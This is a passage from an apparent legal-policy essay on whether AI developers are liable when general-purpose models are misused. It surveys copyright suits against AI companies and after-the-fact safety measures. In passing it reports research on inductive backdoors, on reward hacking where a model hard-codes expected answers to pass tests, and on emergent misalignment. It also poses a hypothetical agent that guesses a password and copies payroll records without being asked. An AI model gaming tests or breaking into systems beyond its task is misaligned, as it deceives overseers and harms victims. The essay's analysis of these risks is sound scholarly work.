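*Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, describes a model fine-tuned on 90 personal details that match Adolf Hitler's biography. Each detail was harmless and none identified him by itself, so a developer screening the examples individually would have found nothing to remove. After the fine-tuning, the model answered as Hitler and behaved badly in other ways too. However, researchers at OpenAI found in 2025 that a few hundred harmless examples were enough to bring an affected model back to normal.

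Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Mythos Preview sorts such problems by where they come from, which complicates the question of what a developer aimed at. In one category, direct misalignment, training rewards the bad behaviour itself. A developer might reward a model whenever its code passes a set of tests, and the model might learn to write the expected answers into the code, then do the same for customers. The developer wanted working code but rewarded cheating. The behaviour was unintended if "aimed at" refers to the developer's wishes, but if it refers to what the training rewarded, the developer produced the behaviour as directly as any other skill.

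Anthropic inspects its training exercises for mistakes of this kind. It found and fixed many before training Mythos Preview, but acknowledged that it found others only after the model had trained on them. In emergent misalignment, by contrast, training rewards a narrow fault and a different, broader one appears. Anthropic says small changes to its normal training have not readily produced a model that consistently pursues bad goals. It finds this only somewhat reassuring, because it did that research on much less capable models.

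Emergent misalignment is clearly unintended, and before 2025 hardly anyone would have predicted it. A firm that fine-tunes a model on flawed code today can't call the result unforeseeable, because there is now published evidence of what might follow. The finding is less relevant to the running example, where the model did not volunteer an attack. A subscriber asked for one, and the model's ability to supply it was what mattered.

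### Can developers remove an ability they do not want?

Leaving attack skills out of training has not been enough to prevent them, as Opus 5 showed. Anthropic took a more active approach with an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7. ITPro quotes the company as saying that it "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities" during training, which means lowering attack skill while leaving other skills alone. This may have worked to some extent. Mowshowitz, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, judged the model more capable than Opus 4.6 overall but similar in cybersecurity. But there was no untreated version for comparison, so it is hard to tell how much of this resulted from Anthropic's efforts.

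Filtering the training data goes further, because a model cannot memorise text it was not trained on. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues removed documents that could help someone cause biological harm, then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on the remaining data. One filter searched for suspicious terms, and an AI classifier then examined the documents it flagged. The filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training. The resulting models had much less knowledge of dangerous biology, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

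The researchers then tried to put the knowledge back by training the filtered models on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats over 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this far better than models whose developers had added safeguards after the main training. This matters most for open-weight models, because someone who downloads one can remove its refusals fairly easily but would have to supply any missing knowledge. Supplying it can be easy, however. A filtered model could still use the relevant information when the researchers included it in the prompt, as a search tool might.

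The method probably would not work for the running example. Dangerous biology is partly a body of facts, and a developer can remove many of the documents that contain them without making a model much worse at writing letters or software. Skill at attacking computers depends much less on particular documents. If Anthropic's account is right, it comes from the ability to read code, notice mistakes and keep working at a problem, which is what customers of a coding model are paying for. A developer that filtered out enough material to prevent it would probably no longer have a coding model worth selling. The company could have tested for the skill before launch and decided who would get the model and which requests to block, but it had little prospect of building the same product without the skill.

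## Where do the tests break down when applied to a general-purpose model?

The tests break down mainly because they almost always produce the same result. A general-purpose model always has lawful uses, so a developer that does not encourage misuse escapes liability, however much damage the model does and whatever the developer later learns about it. The law has long accepted some of this for computers in order to protect useful tools. But two difficulties are largely new: nobody can identify the part of a model that does the harm, and a model can cause harm that no person chose.

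### The running example under each test

Copyright law would not govern a break-in to a payroll system, but if a court borrowed its rules, the firm would first need a direct wrongdoer. The subscriber is one. The subscriber's disappearance does not matter because, as Lee and colleagues note, a plaintiff need not sue the direct wrongdoer or win against them first.

The firm would then have to prove inducement but couldn't, because the company advertised the model for chat and coding and forbade using it for attacks. The firm could argue instead that the company had tailored the model to break-ins, but customers use the model for many lawful jobs. A claim under a primary-purpose statute would also fail, because attacks account for a tiny part of the model's usefulness.

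That may be the right result for a company that trained its model to refuse to help with attacks and added a filter when the refusals proved too weak. But a company that acted less responsibly would get the same result.

| Change to the facts | Is the company liable? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| It finds the ability before launch and launches anyway | No | Knowing about misuse is not encouraging it |
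| It releases the weights and so has no account to close | No | The downloaded model still has lawful uses |
| It never builds a filter | No | A missing filter can only support other evidence of intent |
| The break-in costs the victim $100 million | No | None of the tests takes account of the loss |
| The model breaks in although no user asked it to | No | There may be no wrongdoer for the company to have encouraged |
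| It advertises the model to hackers | Yes | Advertising an unlawful use is inducement |

A few of the statutes, such as section 3A of the UK's Computer Misuse Act, would give a different answer, but only because they test the supplier's belief instead of the tool's main purpose. For copyright claims, *Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Copyright Liability in Cox* (2026), an advisory from the law firm Arnold & Porter, interprets the law to mean that users' infringement should not by itself make an AI developer liable if the developer does not "market, design, or otherwise steer" its tool toward infringement.

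### A billion requests

Suppose people send the model a billion requests in a year, and one in a million leads to a break-in. That makes 1,000 break-ins. Suppose also that each lawful request is worth a dollar to the person who makes it.

| | $100 of damage per break-in | $100 million of damage per break-in |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful share of requests | 99.9999% | 99.9999% |
| Value of the lawful requests | About $1 billion | About $1 billion |
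| Total damage | $100,000 | $100 billion |
| Substantial lawful use? | Yes | Yes |
| Liable for supplying the model? | No | No |

In the right-hand column, the model does a hundred times as much harm as good, but the company is just as safe from liability as in the left-hand column. A stricter version of the test would not help. Breyer and Ginsburg disagreed about whether 10% lawful use was enough, but both looked at shares of use, and here the unlawful share is negligible.

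Suppose a filter would stop 90% of the break-ins. It costs $1 million to run and wrongly refuses one lawful request in a thousand, which costs users another $1 million. The filter would prevent $90,000 of damage in the first case and $90 billion in the second. Its benefits would exceed its total cost once the average break-in does more than about $2,200 of damage. Posner's cost test would easily distinguish the two cases, but under *Cox* the company could leave the filter off in both.

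Counting uses worked tolerably well in copyright because one pirated song does about as much harm as another, so the share of unlawful uses was a rough guide to the harm. This method fails for a general-purpose model because one misuse can be a million times worse than another.

Ordinary computers raise the same objection. All hackers use them, and hardly anyone thinks the manufacturers should pay for break-ins. But a hacker with a laptop still needs to know how to attack a network, and a model can supply that knowledge to someone who lacks it. Once a manufacturer has sold a laptop, it also has no cheap way to block attacks, while the company that runs a hosted model does.

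There is still a good case for sparing general tools from liability, because a developer collects only a small part of the value its product creates. Suppose users make a billion requests, each worth $1 to them on average, and pay one cent per request. The company earns $10 million from a service worth $1 billion to its users. Suppose also that criminals use the model in 1,000 break-ins that cost victims $100,000 each, for a total of $100 million. The model does ten times as much good as harm, yet a company that had to pay for all the harm would lose at least $90 million. It could raise its prices, but lawful customers would be paying for other people's crimes, and some would switch to open-weight models they could run themselves.

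This is a strong argument against making developers pay for every misuse. It is much weaker against requiring a cheap precaution, because a company that spends $1 million on a filter stays in business. Defenders of the tests would have to rely on Breyer's point that judges are bad at redesigning products. He has some support here, because no court would have figures this precise. Nobody could say in advance what a typical break-in would cost or how many lawful requests a filter would refuse.

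### Attack code is also code

The company intended its model to write code but not attacks, even though an attack is a piece of code. Whether the company intended the harmful ability therefore depends on how broadly a court describes that ability.

| Description of the ability | Did the company intend it? | Does it have lawful uses? |
|---|---|---|
| Writing software | Yes | Yes, countless |
| Finding flaws in software and showing how to exploit them | In part, since finding flaws is part of repairing code | Yes, in security testing |
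| Writing attacks on networks for people who have no permission to enter them | No | No |

Only the last description leaves the ability with no lawful uses, because it includes the wrongful act itself. A court could condemn almost any product by describing it that way. The Betamax, for example, could be described as a machine for making unlawful recordings.

Patent judges have avoided this problem by looking for a removable part, such as the chip in Quanta's disc drives or the calendar in Outlook. Nobody knows how to remove a coding model's ability to exploit software flaws this way, because the model uses much the same abilities to repair them.

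The biggest difference between a model and a computer is that the computer, though at least as general, cannot attack anything until someone writes a program for the purpose. Lawmakers could therefore apply their tests to the program and not the computer, as the Budapest Convention does. With a model, the attack program does not exist until a user asks for it, so until then the tests can only be applied to the model, which is also general-purpose.

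A defender of the tests could answer that the maker's own words usually settle how a model's purpose is described. *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers* (2026), which addresses child sexual abuse images, says that a provider's intent is easier to prove if the stated purpose of its model mentions nudity and the circumstances suggest misuse. Some small add-on files for adapting image models even have the stated purpose of producing abuse images. The paper finds liability harder to establish for the developer of the underlying model, who is further removed from the user.

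A product's design can also settle how it is described. Arnold & Porter think copyright owners would still have a claim against an AI company that built "workflows specifically for unauthorized reproduction". Such a workflow is a removable part, much like the calendar in Outlook. The tests can therefore work for many products that companies build around a model, but they work badly for the bare model and give its developer a reason to describe it as vaguely as possible.

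A filter that recognises requests for attacks can separate them from ordinary coding far better than anyone can by inspecting the weights. A victim could therefore argue that answering those requests is a distinct service, which the company can offer or withhold. *Foundation Models and Fair Use* (2023) takes nearly the opposite view, that a company adding filters reduces its liability partly "by making a product that is not designed to facilitate infringement". That seems right for a company that keeps its filter on, because otherwise companies would be legally better off not building one. The victim's argument is much stronger against a company that has a working filter but sells unfiltered access to anyone who pays extra.

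Replacing purpose with foreseeability does not remove the difficulty, because the result still depends on how generally the harm is described. Nobody could have foreseen the particular attack on the payroll system, but a developer could easily foresee that someone would misuse a strong coding model. *Acting with AI* (2026) discusses a proposal to use the general description, on the ground that failures of AI systems to behave as intended are foreseeable as a class. It accepts that this helps to establish a duty of care, but finds that it does not settle how to divide the fault between the people and companies involved. Foreseeability is still an improvement, because describing the risk generally makes the developer's precautions relevant, which describing the purpose generally does not.

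### What the company learns after launch

The company had no purpose concerning break-ins when it chose its training data, because nobody there knew the model could carry them out. After the researchers reported their finding, the company had to decide whether to keep selling the model, and a test limited to the model's design does not cover that decision.

The ability itself was there from the start. Cooper and Grimmelmann, two of Lee's co-authors, make a similar point about copyright in *The Files are in the Computer* (2024). OpenAI had said that its training stopped ChatGPT from memorising text, but researchers at Google DeepMind then found a way to extract large amounts of memorised text from it. Cooper and Grimmelmann argue that ChatGPT had memorised this text before anyone found a way to extract it. They compare it to the papyrus scrolls that Vesuvius buried in AD 79, which held their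 text for centuries before anyone could read them.

In copyright law, the earlier date, when the model was trained, can matter a great deal. Direct infringement does not require knowledge or intent, so if a court treats a model as a copy of the books it has memorised, the developer infringed by training it. Attack skill has no equivalent, because a model that merely has the skill has not yet harmed anyone. The firm therefore has to rely on what the developer did after the discovery, and under *Cox* continuing to serve the model with that knowledge is not enough.

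The American Enterprise Institute's *Sony Loss Strengthens Sony Standard in Cox ISP Copyright Decision* reads *Cox* as extending the Betamax rule to providers that have ongoing contact with their customers and could in theory monitor and control misuse. Justice Sotomayor objected in *Cox* that an internet provider could now sell a connection to a company it knew ran a website hosting only pirated works. The AI equivalent would be a company that sees a subscriber obtain three working attacks from its model and still renews the subscription.

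The majority's rule makes more sense for internet providers than for companies that host models. A single connection may serve a household, a coffee shop or a college dormitory, so closing it punishes people who did nothing wrong. A provider that faced liability after every notice might also close accounts over unproven accusations. These reasons carry less weight for a hosted model, because the company can refuse a single request without closing the account.

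*Contributory Copyright Infringement* (2026), which appeared three weeks before the decision, also distinguished AI companies from passive internet providers because of this control. One of its examples was removing a copyrighted book from the training data so that the model cannot quote it. That method would not work well for removing a model's ability to help with attacks.

Sony always knew that a Betamax could record television, but the maker of a general-purpose model may discover only after the sale what its product can do. This problem is less familiar than that of continuing to serve a known wrongdoer, which is an old one, as *Cox* shows.

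A few design-purpose statutes can take account of a newly discovered use, as the US wiretapping law does with the birdwatchers' transmitter. But this helps only when that use outweighs all the others, which will almost never happen with a general-purpose model.

### Harm that nobody chose

In a variation of this example, the customer is innocent. The model runs as an agent, a system that carries out a series of steps on a computer without approval for each one. The customer asks it to find out why a client has not paid an invoice. The model guesses a password, enters the client's accounts and copies the payroll records along with the answer. The customer did not want this and had no reason to expect it.

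O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, predict that AI agents will become increasingly capable of actions that would be illegal if a human performed them. Secondary liability, however, requires a wrong by someone else. Laws against computer intrusion generally apply only to a person who acts knowingly or intentionally. If an agent breaks into a computer system and no person knew of or intended the intrusion, the company cannot have induced anyone to commit the offence.

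Even a user who plans a crime may not be liable for a different crime that an AI agent commits. According to *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), the user is generally responsible if the AI commits a larger crime of the same kind and the user foresaw it as possible, but is not liable for an unrelated crime that they neither intended nor foresaw.

Criminal law has a doctrine for wrongs committed through someone who is not to blame. An adult who sends a small child to steal a purse is guilty of the theft, and the child is an "innocent agent". *Operational Agency* (2026) argues that AI fits this doctrine perfectly. The doctrine probably does fit when a thief instructs a model, but it does not help when nobody behind the model has a guilty mind.

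Making the model a legal person would not solve the problem either, according to a paper by Shruti Rajagopalan quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026). The law has long recognised non-human persons, including corporations, Hindu idols and rivers, but each acted through human officeholders whom the law could "locate, question, prosecute, and replace". An AI agent may have no such officeholder.

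The best-known response is Ayres and Balkin's *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024). They observe that many legal rules depend on intention, which AI programs lack in the human sense. If those rules stay the same, people may escape liability by using a program. Their guiding principle is that using an AI agent instead of a human one should not lower a person's duty of care.

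Ayres and Balkin propose two remedies. A court could presume that the program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Alternatively, it could hold the people who design, maintain and use the program to a standard of reasonable care, even where the law would require recklessness, knowledge or purpose from a human who did the same thing. Under the first remedy, a court in the invoice case would consider whether break-ins were a foreseeable result of giving the model such tasks. If they were, it would treat the model as having intended the break-in and hold responsible whoever stood in the position of the model's employer. Under the second, the court would examine how the company had trained, tested and restricted the model. For defamatory output, they would also require designers to keep updating their systems as new problems appear. A similar duty here would cover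 abilities that a company discovers after launch.

They argue that the law requires proof of a guilty mind mainly to protect human freedom. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the US Supreme Court held that prosecutors in a case about online threats must show that the speaker had some awareness of how threatening the words were, partly because convicting people without that proof would frighten others out of lawful speech. This concern does not apply to a program, which has no freedom to protect and cannot be frightened by a rule.

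This argument is more convincing about programs than about the people who build them. Engineers can be frightened off, which was Breyer's worry. The argument also fits the invoice case better than it fits the original example. In the original example, the subscriber had a criminal intention and the company had lawful ones. The company escaped liability because a design-purpose test protects a maker with lawful intentions, not because intentions were missing. A rule of reasonable care might still be better in that case, but for some reason other than the model's lack of a mind. Ayres and Balkin supply one when they compare a language model to a badly designed product, whose maker is responsible for misuse that a reasonable designer would expect.

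In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) offer factors for deciding when the law should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular doctrine. They cite experiments in which agents persisted with goals and formed their own strategies. People or companies would be responsible for conduct treated as intentional, and the system would not become a legal person. This approach would avoid presuming intention behind every foreseeable accident, but developers would find it harder to predict the outcome.

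### Is the model's answer the company's own act?

A court could avoid having to look for a wrongdoer by treating the model's output as the company's own act. Liability would then be direct, and the design-purpose tests would not apply.

Lee and colleagues explain how this might work in copyright. If a user asks an image service for "elsa and anna from frozen", the user has chosen to copy, and the service is like a shop with self-service photocopiers. If the user asks only for "heroic princesses" and the service draws Elsa and Anna, the user is innocent. The service is then more like a bookshop that stocks pirated editions among genuine ones and hands a customer a pirated one. The user and the service could both be direct infringers if the user asks for a *Frozen 3* screenplay from a service fine-tuned to write film sequels. Lee and colleagues doubt that a court would find no direct infringer,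 since nobody would then be liable.

Under this approach, the subscriber in the original example resembles the customer at the photocopier, while the invoice case is more like the heroic princesses. But courts can fill the gap in copyright because direct infringement requires no guilty mind. In the invoice case, even if the break-in counts as the company's act, the firm would still need a law that does not require intent. The approach also works best for hosted models. If the customer had downloaded the weights and run the model at home, the company would look more like a manufacturer of photocopiers.

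*Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) regards making users strictly liable for all infringing output as neither just nor effective. It proposes that the provider pay whenever the copied work appears too often in the training data. Liability would then depend on a measurable fact rather than a judgment about blame, though the method needs specially prepared data and privacy techniques that are a significant burden. The same test could not be applied to a model's attack skill, because that skill does not come from a particular document whose copies a court could count.

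The inducement test would work awkwardly if the model's words were treated as the company's. In *Grokster*, the Court listed "instructing how to engage in an infringing use" among the active steps that show inducement. A model that explains an attack line by line gives instructions of that kind. If those instructions are the company's, a general-purpose developer would meet the test after any harmful answer, although such developers otherwise almost never meet it.

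Ayres and Balkin would not treat a model's harmful instructions as inducement, because they think a language model lacks the intention that inducement requires. They seem to be right about *Grokster*, where instructions mattered as evidence of what the people running the company wanted, since no employee wrote the model's answer. But the result is hard to defend as policy. A company could be liable if one of its support staff explained an attack to a customer, but not if its model gave the same explanation a thousand times. Ayres and Balkin themselves want to prevent companies from gaining this advantage by replacing people with programs. The problem is new to AI, since a Betamax did not generate instructions for its owner.

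### Do intent tests discourage safety testing?

A developer learns what its model can do mostly by testing it, so a rule that penalises knowledge also penalises testing. *Contributory Copyright Infringement* made this criticism of rules that require actual knowledge, arguing that they encourage wilful blindness by letting AI companies ignore obvious risks. It also warned that liability regardless of knowledge would burden innovation too heavily.

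*Cox* changed these incentives. Because even actual knowledge is not enough for liability, a developer has little to fear from looking for dangers, but it also has little to gain, since it was already safe from liability. Sotomayor objected to the rule for internet providers for the same reason.

| What liability depends on | Legal risk of testing | Legal benefit of fixing what the tests find |
|---|---|---|
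| Purpose | Small, unless the records suggest encouragement | Small, because the developer was already safe |
| Actual knowledge | Large, because ignorance was a defence | Large, once the developer knows |
| Reasonable care | Smaller, because failing to test can itself be careless | Large |

A developer faces all three kinds of rule at once. A test report that is harmless under *Cox* could help prove a supplier's belief under section 3A, so a cautious lawyer might still advise against running the test. The tests can also look suspicious, because a company could reuse them as training exercises. A court would need to determine whether the company used the results to restrict the model or to make it better at attacks.

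Reputation, large customers and other laws all push companies to test their models for harmful capabilities. Anthropic looked hard for attack skills in Mythos Preview, published what it found and limited access, although no design-purpose test required any of this. But these pressures are weakest for small or anonymous developers, for whom a legal incentive would be most useful.

Companies avoided knowledge before AI. Pentalpha, for example, did not tell its lawyer that it had copied a competitor's deep fryer. The consequences are worse with AI because anyone could look up the competitor's patent, but if a developer does not test its model, the first person to learn of a dangerous ability may be someone who wants to use it.

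### Which AI developers can rely on the Betamax rule?

Before *Cox*, the Betamax rule seemed to suit developers of open-weight models best. Sony had no contact with its customers after the sale, just as a company that publishes its weights has no contact with the people who download them. A company that hosts its model has a continuing relationship with its users, which a court could have treated as a reason to deny it the same protection. That would have created a strange incentive, because a company that monitored its users and filtered their requests would have been more exposed to liability than one that released its model and gave up control.

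*Cox* largely removed this difference for contributory liability. AEI concludes that AI developers are unlikely to be liable when users decide on their own to generate infringing material. The law firm Banner Witcoff expects developers to compare themselves with Cox, especially those whose models run inside other companies' applications, because they can say they know little about the end users. The comparison is only partly accurate, because a developer that hosts its model can refuse requests even if it doesn't know who sent them.

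Lee and colleagues distinguish a device for making copies, which the Betamax rule covers, from a product that is itself a copy, which it does not. If a court finds that a model's weights contain a copy of a novel, distributing the weights is like selling the novel, and the model's other uses are no defence to direct infringement.

Outside copyright, a defender can similarly argue that design-purpose tests decide only whether a maker must answer for somebody else's wrong. If the company in the example was careless in training or releasing its model, that would be its own wrong, and the model's lawful uses would not by themselves excuse the carelessness. On this view, the tests can rightly spare the makers of general tools as long as another rule covers carelessness.

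## What have courts done with these claims against AI companies?

Since *Cox*, judges have mostly let secondary copyright claims against AI companies proceed when the copyright owner alleged that the company had advertised infringement or built a tool specifically for it. Claims based on a chatbot's ability to reproduce protected text and the company's knowledge of that ability have mostly ended, usually because the plaintiffs withdrew them.

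*Map of US Copyright Litigation v. AI companies* (2026), from the blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World, counted 128 US copyright suits against AI companies by 19 July 2026. Many are mainly about direct infringement, specifically whether a company may copy works without permission to train a model. The rulings on secondary liability have come at the pleading stage, when a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides only whether they describe a legal wrong. A claim that survives this stage can still fail once the company contests the facts.

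| Case | What the company allegedly did | What happened to the contributory claim |
|---|---|---|
| *New York Times v. Microsoft* and related cases | Microsoft and OpenAI ran chatbots that they knew could copy articles for users | Allowed in April 2025, withdrawn in June 2026 |
| *Concord v. Anthropic* (first suit) | Ran a chatbot that it knew people asked for lyrics | Allowed in October 2025, withdrawn in April 2026 |
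| *Nazemian v. NVIDIA* | Gave customers scripts for downloading a dataset that included pirated books | Allowed in May 2026 |
| *Disney v. MiniMax* | Advertised a video generator with the studios' characters | Allowed in May 2026 |
| *Strike 3 v. Meta* | Set up a system that its staff used to download films | Allowed in June 2026 |
| *Disney v. Midjourney* | Ran an image generator that draws the studios' characters | Challenged in July 2026, undecided in mid-October |
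| *Andersen v. Stability AI* | Distributed an image model built largely on artists' work | Allowed in August 2024, before *Cox* |

### Before *Cox*, knowledge was usually enough

The New York Times and other news organisations alleged that people used OpenAI's and Microsoft's products to get copies of their articles. On 4 April 2025 Judge Sidney Stein, of the federal court in Manhattan, let the contributory infringement claim go ahead. To do so, he needed some sign that users had infringed. According to IPWatchdog's *New York Judge Keeps Key Aspects of Suit Against OpenAI Alive* (2025), he found it in the news organisations' many examples of copied outputs and in "widely publicized" infringement by users.

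Stein also thought it plausible that the companies knew or should have known about this infringement. Loeb & Loeb's *New York Times v. Microsoft Corp* (2025), a law firm's summary, lists his reasons: there had been published reports of copying, the Times had complained to the companies before suing, and the companies' business relied heavily on copyrighted works. Stein rejected the defence that the products had substantial lawful uses. Under *Cox*, that defence would have defeated the claim unless the news organisations could show inducement.

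Music publishers led by Concord and Universal had more trouble identifying anyone who had directly infringed their copyrights. In March 2025 Judge Eumi Lee, of the federal court in San Jose, dismissed their secondary liability claims against Anthropic. As Loeb & Loeb's *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2025) explains, they had alleged only that unidentified users might ask Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, for copyrighted lyrics. The publishers amended their complaint, and in October Lee let the claims proceed. Law360's *Music Publishers Can Pursue Copyright Suit Against Anthropic* (2025) reported that she now found it plausible that Anthropic knew people were using Claude to produce lyrics.

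Plaintiffs often find examples of copying by testing a chatbot themselves, which is weak evidence of what customers do. When news publishers sued the AI company Cohere, Cohere objected that their investigators had broken its terms of service to get copied articles, and that no genuine user would do this. Judge Colleen McMahon did not think the objection mattered at the pleading stage. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Reflections on Judge McMahon's denial of partial motion to dismiss* (2025) argued that it should matter later, because if only a skilled investigator can extract the copies, the company's safeguards probably work reasonably well. The AI company in the running example could make a similar point about the subscriber who got round its filter, although that subscriber was a real customer and caused actual damage.

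### The chatbot claims after *Cox*

On the day the Supreme Court decided *Cox*, a federal judge in California let authors add a contributory infringement claim to their suit against Meta. Ritti and Whitford (2026) immediately recognized that the new claim was in doubt in *Cox ruling in US clouds contributory infringement claims against AI companies*. Over the next three months, several plaintiffs dropped similar claims.

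OpenAI asked Stein for judgment on the pleadings, a ruling based only on the parties' written claims and answers. In June 2026, The New York Times (2026) responded by withdrawing its contributory claim against OpenAI. The Center for Investigative Reporting and Ziff Davis, which owns Mashable, also withdrew theirs. Stein (2025), in *Opinion & Order*, had allowed Ziff Davis's claim only six months earlier.

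The Times tried to rewrite its claim against Microsoft to satisfy *Cox*. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *New York Times abandons contributory infringement claim v. OpenAI* quotes the new allegation that Microsoft had built a computing platform "exclusively for OpenAI and designed it specifically to train OpenAI's models". The Times also alleged that Microsoft had selected material for the platform so that Times articles featured disproportionately. Under this theory, OpenAI was the direct infringer, and the training platform was the service Microsoft had tailored to infringement.

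On 6 August Stein refused to let the Times and a group of regional newspapers add their new claims. MLex's *US judge denies motion to amend contributory infringement claims against Microsoft* (2026) quotes his finding that they had not shown good cause "at this late stage of the litigations". He did not decide whether the theory was sound. It would have had difficulties anyway, because a platform for training OpenAI's models works just as well with licensed or public-domain text and so has lawful uses even if it serves only one customer. The selection of Times articles was a better target because it was narrower, but the Times would still have needed a court to find that training on those articles was infringement.

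Stein dismissed the newspapers' old claims with prejudice, so they cannot bring them again. According to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein denies News Plaintiffs leave to add new contributory infringement claim*, he dismissed Ziff Davis's claims about newer models, including GPT-5, without prejudice, so it can bring those again. In September, Microsoft (2026) asked him to rule the same way on claims by book authors, quoting his August statement that material contribution "is not a valid theory of contributory liability for copyright infringement".

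The music publishers had already withdrawn both their contributory and vicarious claims in the first suit against Anthropic. Concord Music Group's *Publishers' Notice of Voluntary Dismissal of Counts II and III With Prejudice* (2026), filed on 20 April, gives no reason. *Cox* would explain why they dropped the contributory claim but not the vicarious one, since the Supreme Court had not changed the law on vicarious liability. Anthropic was then preparing to ask for summary judgment, the stage at which a plaintiff must produce evidence, and the publishers may have had too little evidence of copying by ordinary users.

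### Scripts inside a general-purpose platform

NVIDIA supplies the NeMo Megatron Framework, a toolkit for building and training language models. Three authors alleged that the company gave customers scripts that download a dataset called The Pile and prepare it for training. The Pile included a collection of about 196,640 books, which the authors said came from pirate libraries.

NVIDIA (2026) argued that the case was like *Cox*. It said that its toolkit was a general-purpose platform with many lawful uses, and that it had not advertised the toolkit for infringement. It argued that the plaintiffs were complaining only that it knew what customers might download and had failed to stop them.

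On 5 May 2026, Judge Jon Tigar, a federal judge in northern California, let the contributory claim proceed. Loeb & Loeb's *Nazemian v. NVIDIA Corporation* explains that he considered the scripts separately from the toolkit. The plaintiffs alleged that the scripts had no purpose except to speed up infringement, which was enough to allege a service tailored to infringement. He found that they had also adequately alleged inducement, because they claimed NVIDIA had encouraged customers to infringe by writing and distributing code for downloading copyrighted files. NVIDIA argued that inducement requires advertising or promotion, but Tigar treated advertising as only one example of an active step to encourage infringement.

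*Cox* left open whether a copyright owner could single out one part of a larger product, and at least one judge has now accepted that approach. The Federal Circuit reasoned similarly in patent cases about Quanta's disc drives and Outlook's calendar.

NVIDIA may still win on the facts. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit (2026) points out that the plaintiffs have yet to prove that the company designed the scripts with infringing intent, or that The Pile contained their books. The Pile also included material from outside the book collection, so NVIDIA could argue that the scripts do have a lawful use. Tigar would then have to decide whether to describe the scripts as tools for downloading training text or, more narrowly, as tools for downloading pirated books, and the result might depend on his choice.

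### Advertising with famous characters

MiniMax, a Shanghai company, runs Hailuo AI, which makes images and short videos from written prompts. It marketed the service as a "Hollywood studio in your pocket". Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. alleged that MiniMax showed many of their superheroes in advertisements on WeChat, TikTok and Instagram, and paid Instagram users to promote the service with pictures of the studios' characters. The studios sent MiniMax a letter documenting the infringement, but it carried on.

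Bloomberg Law's *Disney's Copyright Suit Against Chinese AI Developer Advances* (2026) reported that on 22 May a federal judge in California refused to dismiss the studios' copyright suit against MiniMax. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Disney Enterprises, Inc. v. Minimax*, the judge held that the studios had adequately alleged inducement because MiniMax had taken affirmative steps through its advertising. A video generator's lawful uses, such as making original films, do not protect a company that promotes unlawful ones. The evidence is in one respect stronger than the advertising in *Kalem*, because MiniMax's advertisements were themselves samples of the alleged infringement.

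Disney and Universal sued Midjourney, another image generator, in June 2025, and the case may show how much promotion is necessary. Radel-Cormann (2025), in *[US] Lawsuit filed by Disney & Universal against Midjourney*, gives one of the studios' examples, the prompt "Chewbacca, screenshot from movie". In July 2026 Midjourney asked for judgment on the contributory claim. MLex's *Midjourney moves for judgment against Disney, Warner's US copyright claims* (2026) summarises Midjourney's argument that some users' misuse of a service does not make the provider liable, and that the studios had not alleged any affirmative encouragement.

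The studios opposed Midjourney's motion for judgment, arguing that their complaints were full of allegations of intent and that the motion ignored their vicarious liability theory, according to MLex's *Warner, Disney oppose judgment in US copyright case against Midjourney* (2026). Midjourney called those allegations conclusions, unreasonable inferences and descriptions of other people's conduct. Judge John Kronstadt had not ruled by 17 October, when PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026) reported on the case.

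If Kronstadt finds nothing comparable to MiniMax's advertising, he will have to decide whether a company is contributorily liable for running an image generator that readily draws protected characters. Under *Cox*, the company probably is not liable. The studios would also have to show that users infringed, which may be harder with images than with downloaded songs. In Bloomberg Law's *Disney's Output Focus Puts Fresh Spin on AI Copyright Litigation*, the lawyer Randall McCarthy observes that a user may change a generated image, so the output is not necessarily the finished work.

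The studios may soon have better evidence of what Midjourney intended. In September a magistrate judge approved an agreement requiring Midjourney to give their lawyers and experts a complete copy of the data it used to train versions 4 to 8 of its image model, including captions. Captions that named the studios' characters would suggest that the company knew the model was learning to draw them, but would not by themselves show that it encouraged anyone to infringe.

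### Could a developer have built a whole model for infringement?

In *Andersen v. Stability AI*, several artists made the most ambitious claim of this kind, arguing that the developer had built its entire image generator, Stable Diffusion, for infringement. Anyone can download the model's weights. The artists alleged that the model was built to a significant extent on copyrighted works and necessarily uses them when it operates (Sookman, 2024). In August 2024 Judge William Orrick thought it plausible that Stability had created the model to facilitate infringement by design, and he let the inducement claim proceed. A similar claim against another company, Runway, also survived (Loeb & Loeb, *Andersen v. Stability*, 2024).

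IPWatchdog's *California Court Issues Mixed Order in Pivotal AI Copyright Case* (2024) quotes Orrick as writing that whether the claim was for direct infringement or inducement "depends on how Stable Diffusion works". After *Cox*, the claim probably still depends on how the model works. If the weights contain copies of the artists' pictures, everyone who downloads the model copies those pictures, and a company that encouraged downloads encouraged copying. If the weights contain no copies, the artists would have to show that Stability encouraged users to make infringing images. They could hardly show that the model was tailored to infringement, because people also use it to make original pictures.

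No court appears to have applied *Cox* to the claim yet. As of February 2026, the summary-judgment hearing was scheduled for 17 February 2027, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Sarah Andersen's copyright lawsuit, the 1st filed v. AI companies* (2026). Orrick's ruling therefore remains the strongest support for treating a general model as a tool for infringement, but he made it under law more favorable to plaintiffs.

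### When the alleged infringers work for the company

Strike 3 Holdings and a related company own adult films. They alleged that people had used Meta's internet connections, and other connections that Meta secretly controlled, to download at least 2,396 of the films for training AI models. Meta replied that employees, contractors or visitors might have downloaded them for personal use.

On 11 June 2026, Judge Lee found Meta's explanation hard to believe (Lee, 2026, *Order Denying Motion to Dismiss*). On some days, different addresses had downloaded pornography, children's cartoons and sitcoms whose file names shared a single word, which suggested an algorithm searching for key terms. She allowed the direct claim against Meta to proceed, along with the claims that it was secondarily liable for its employees' infringement.

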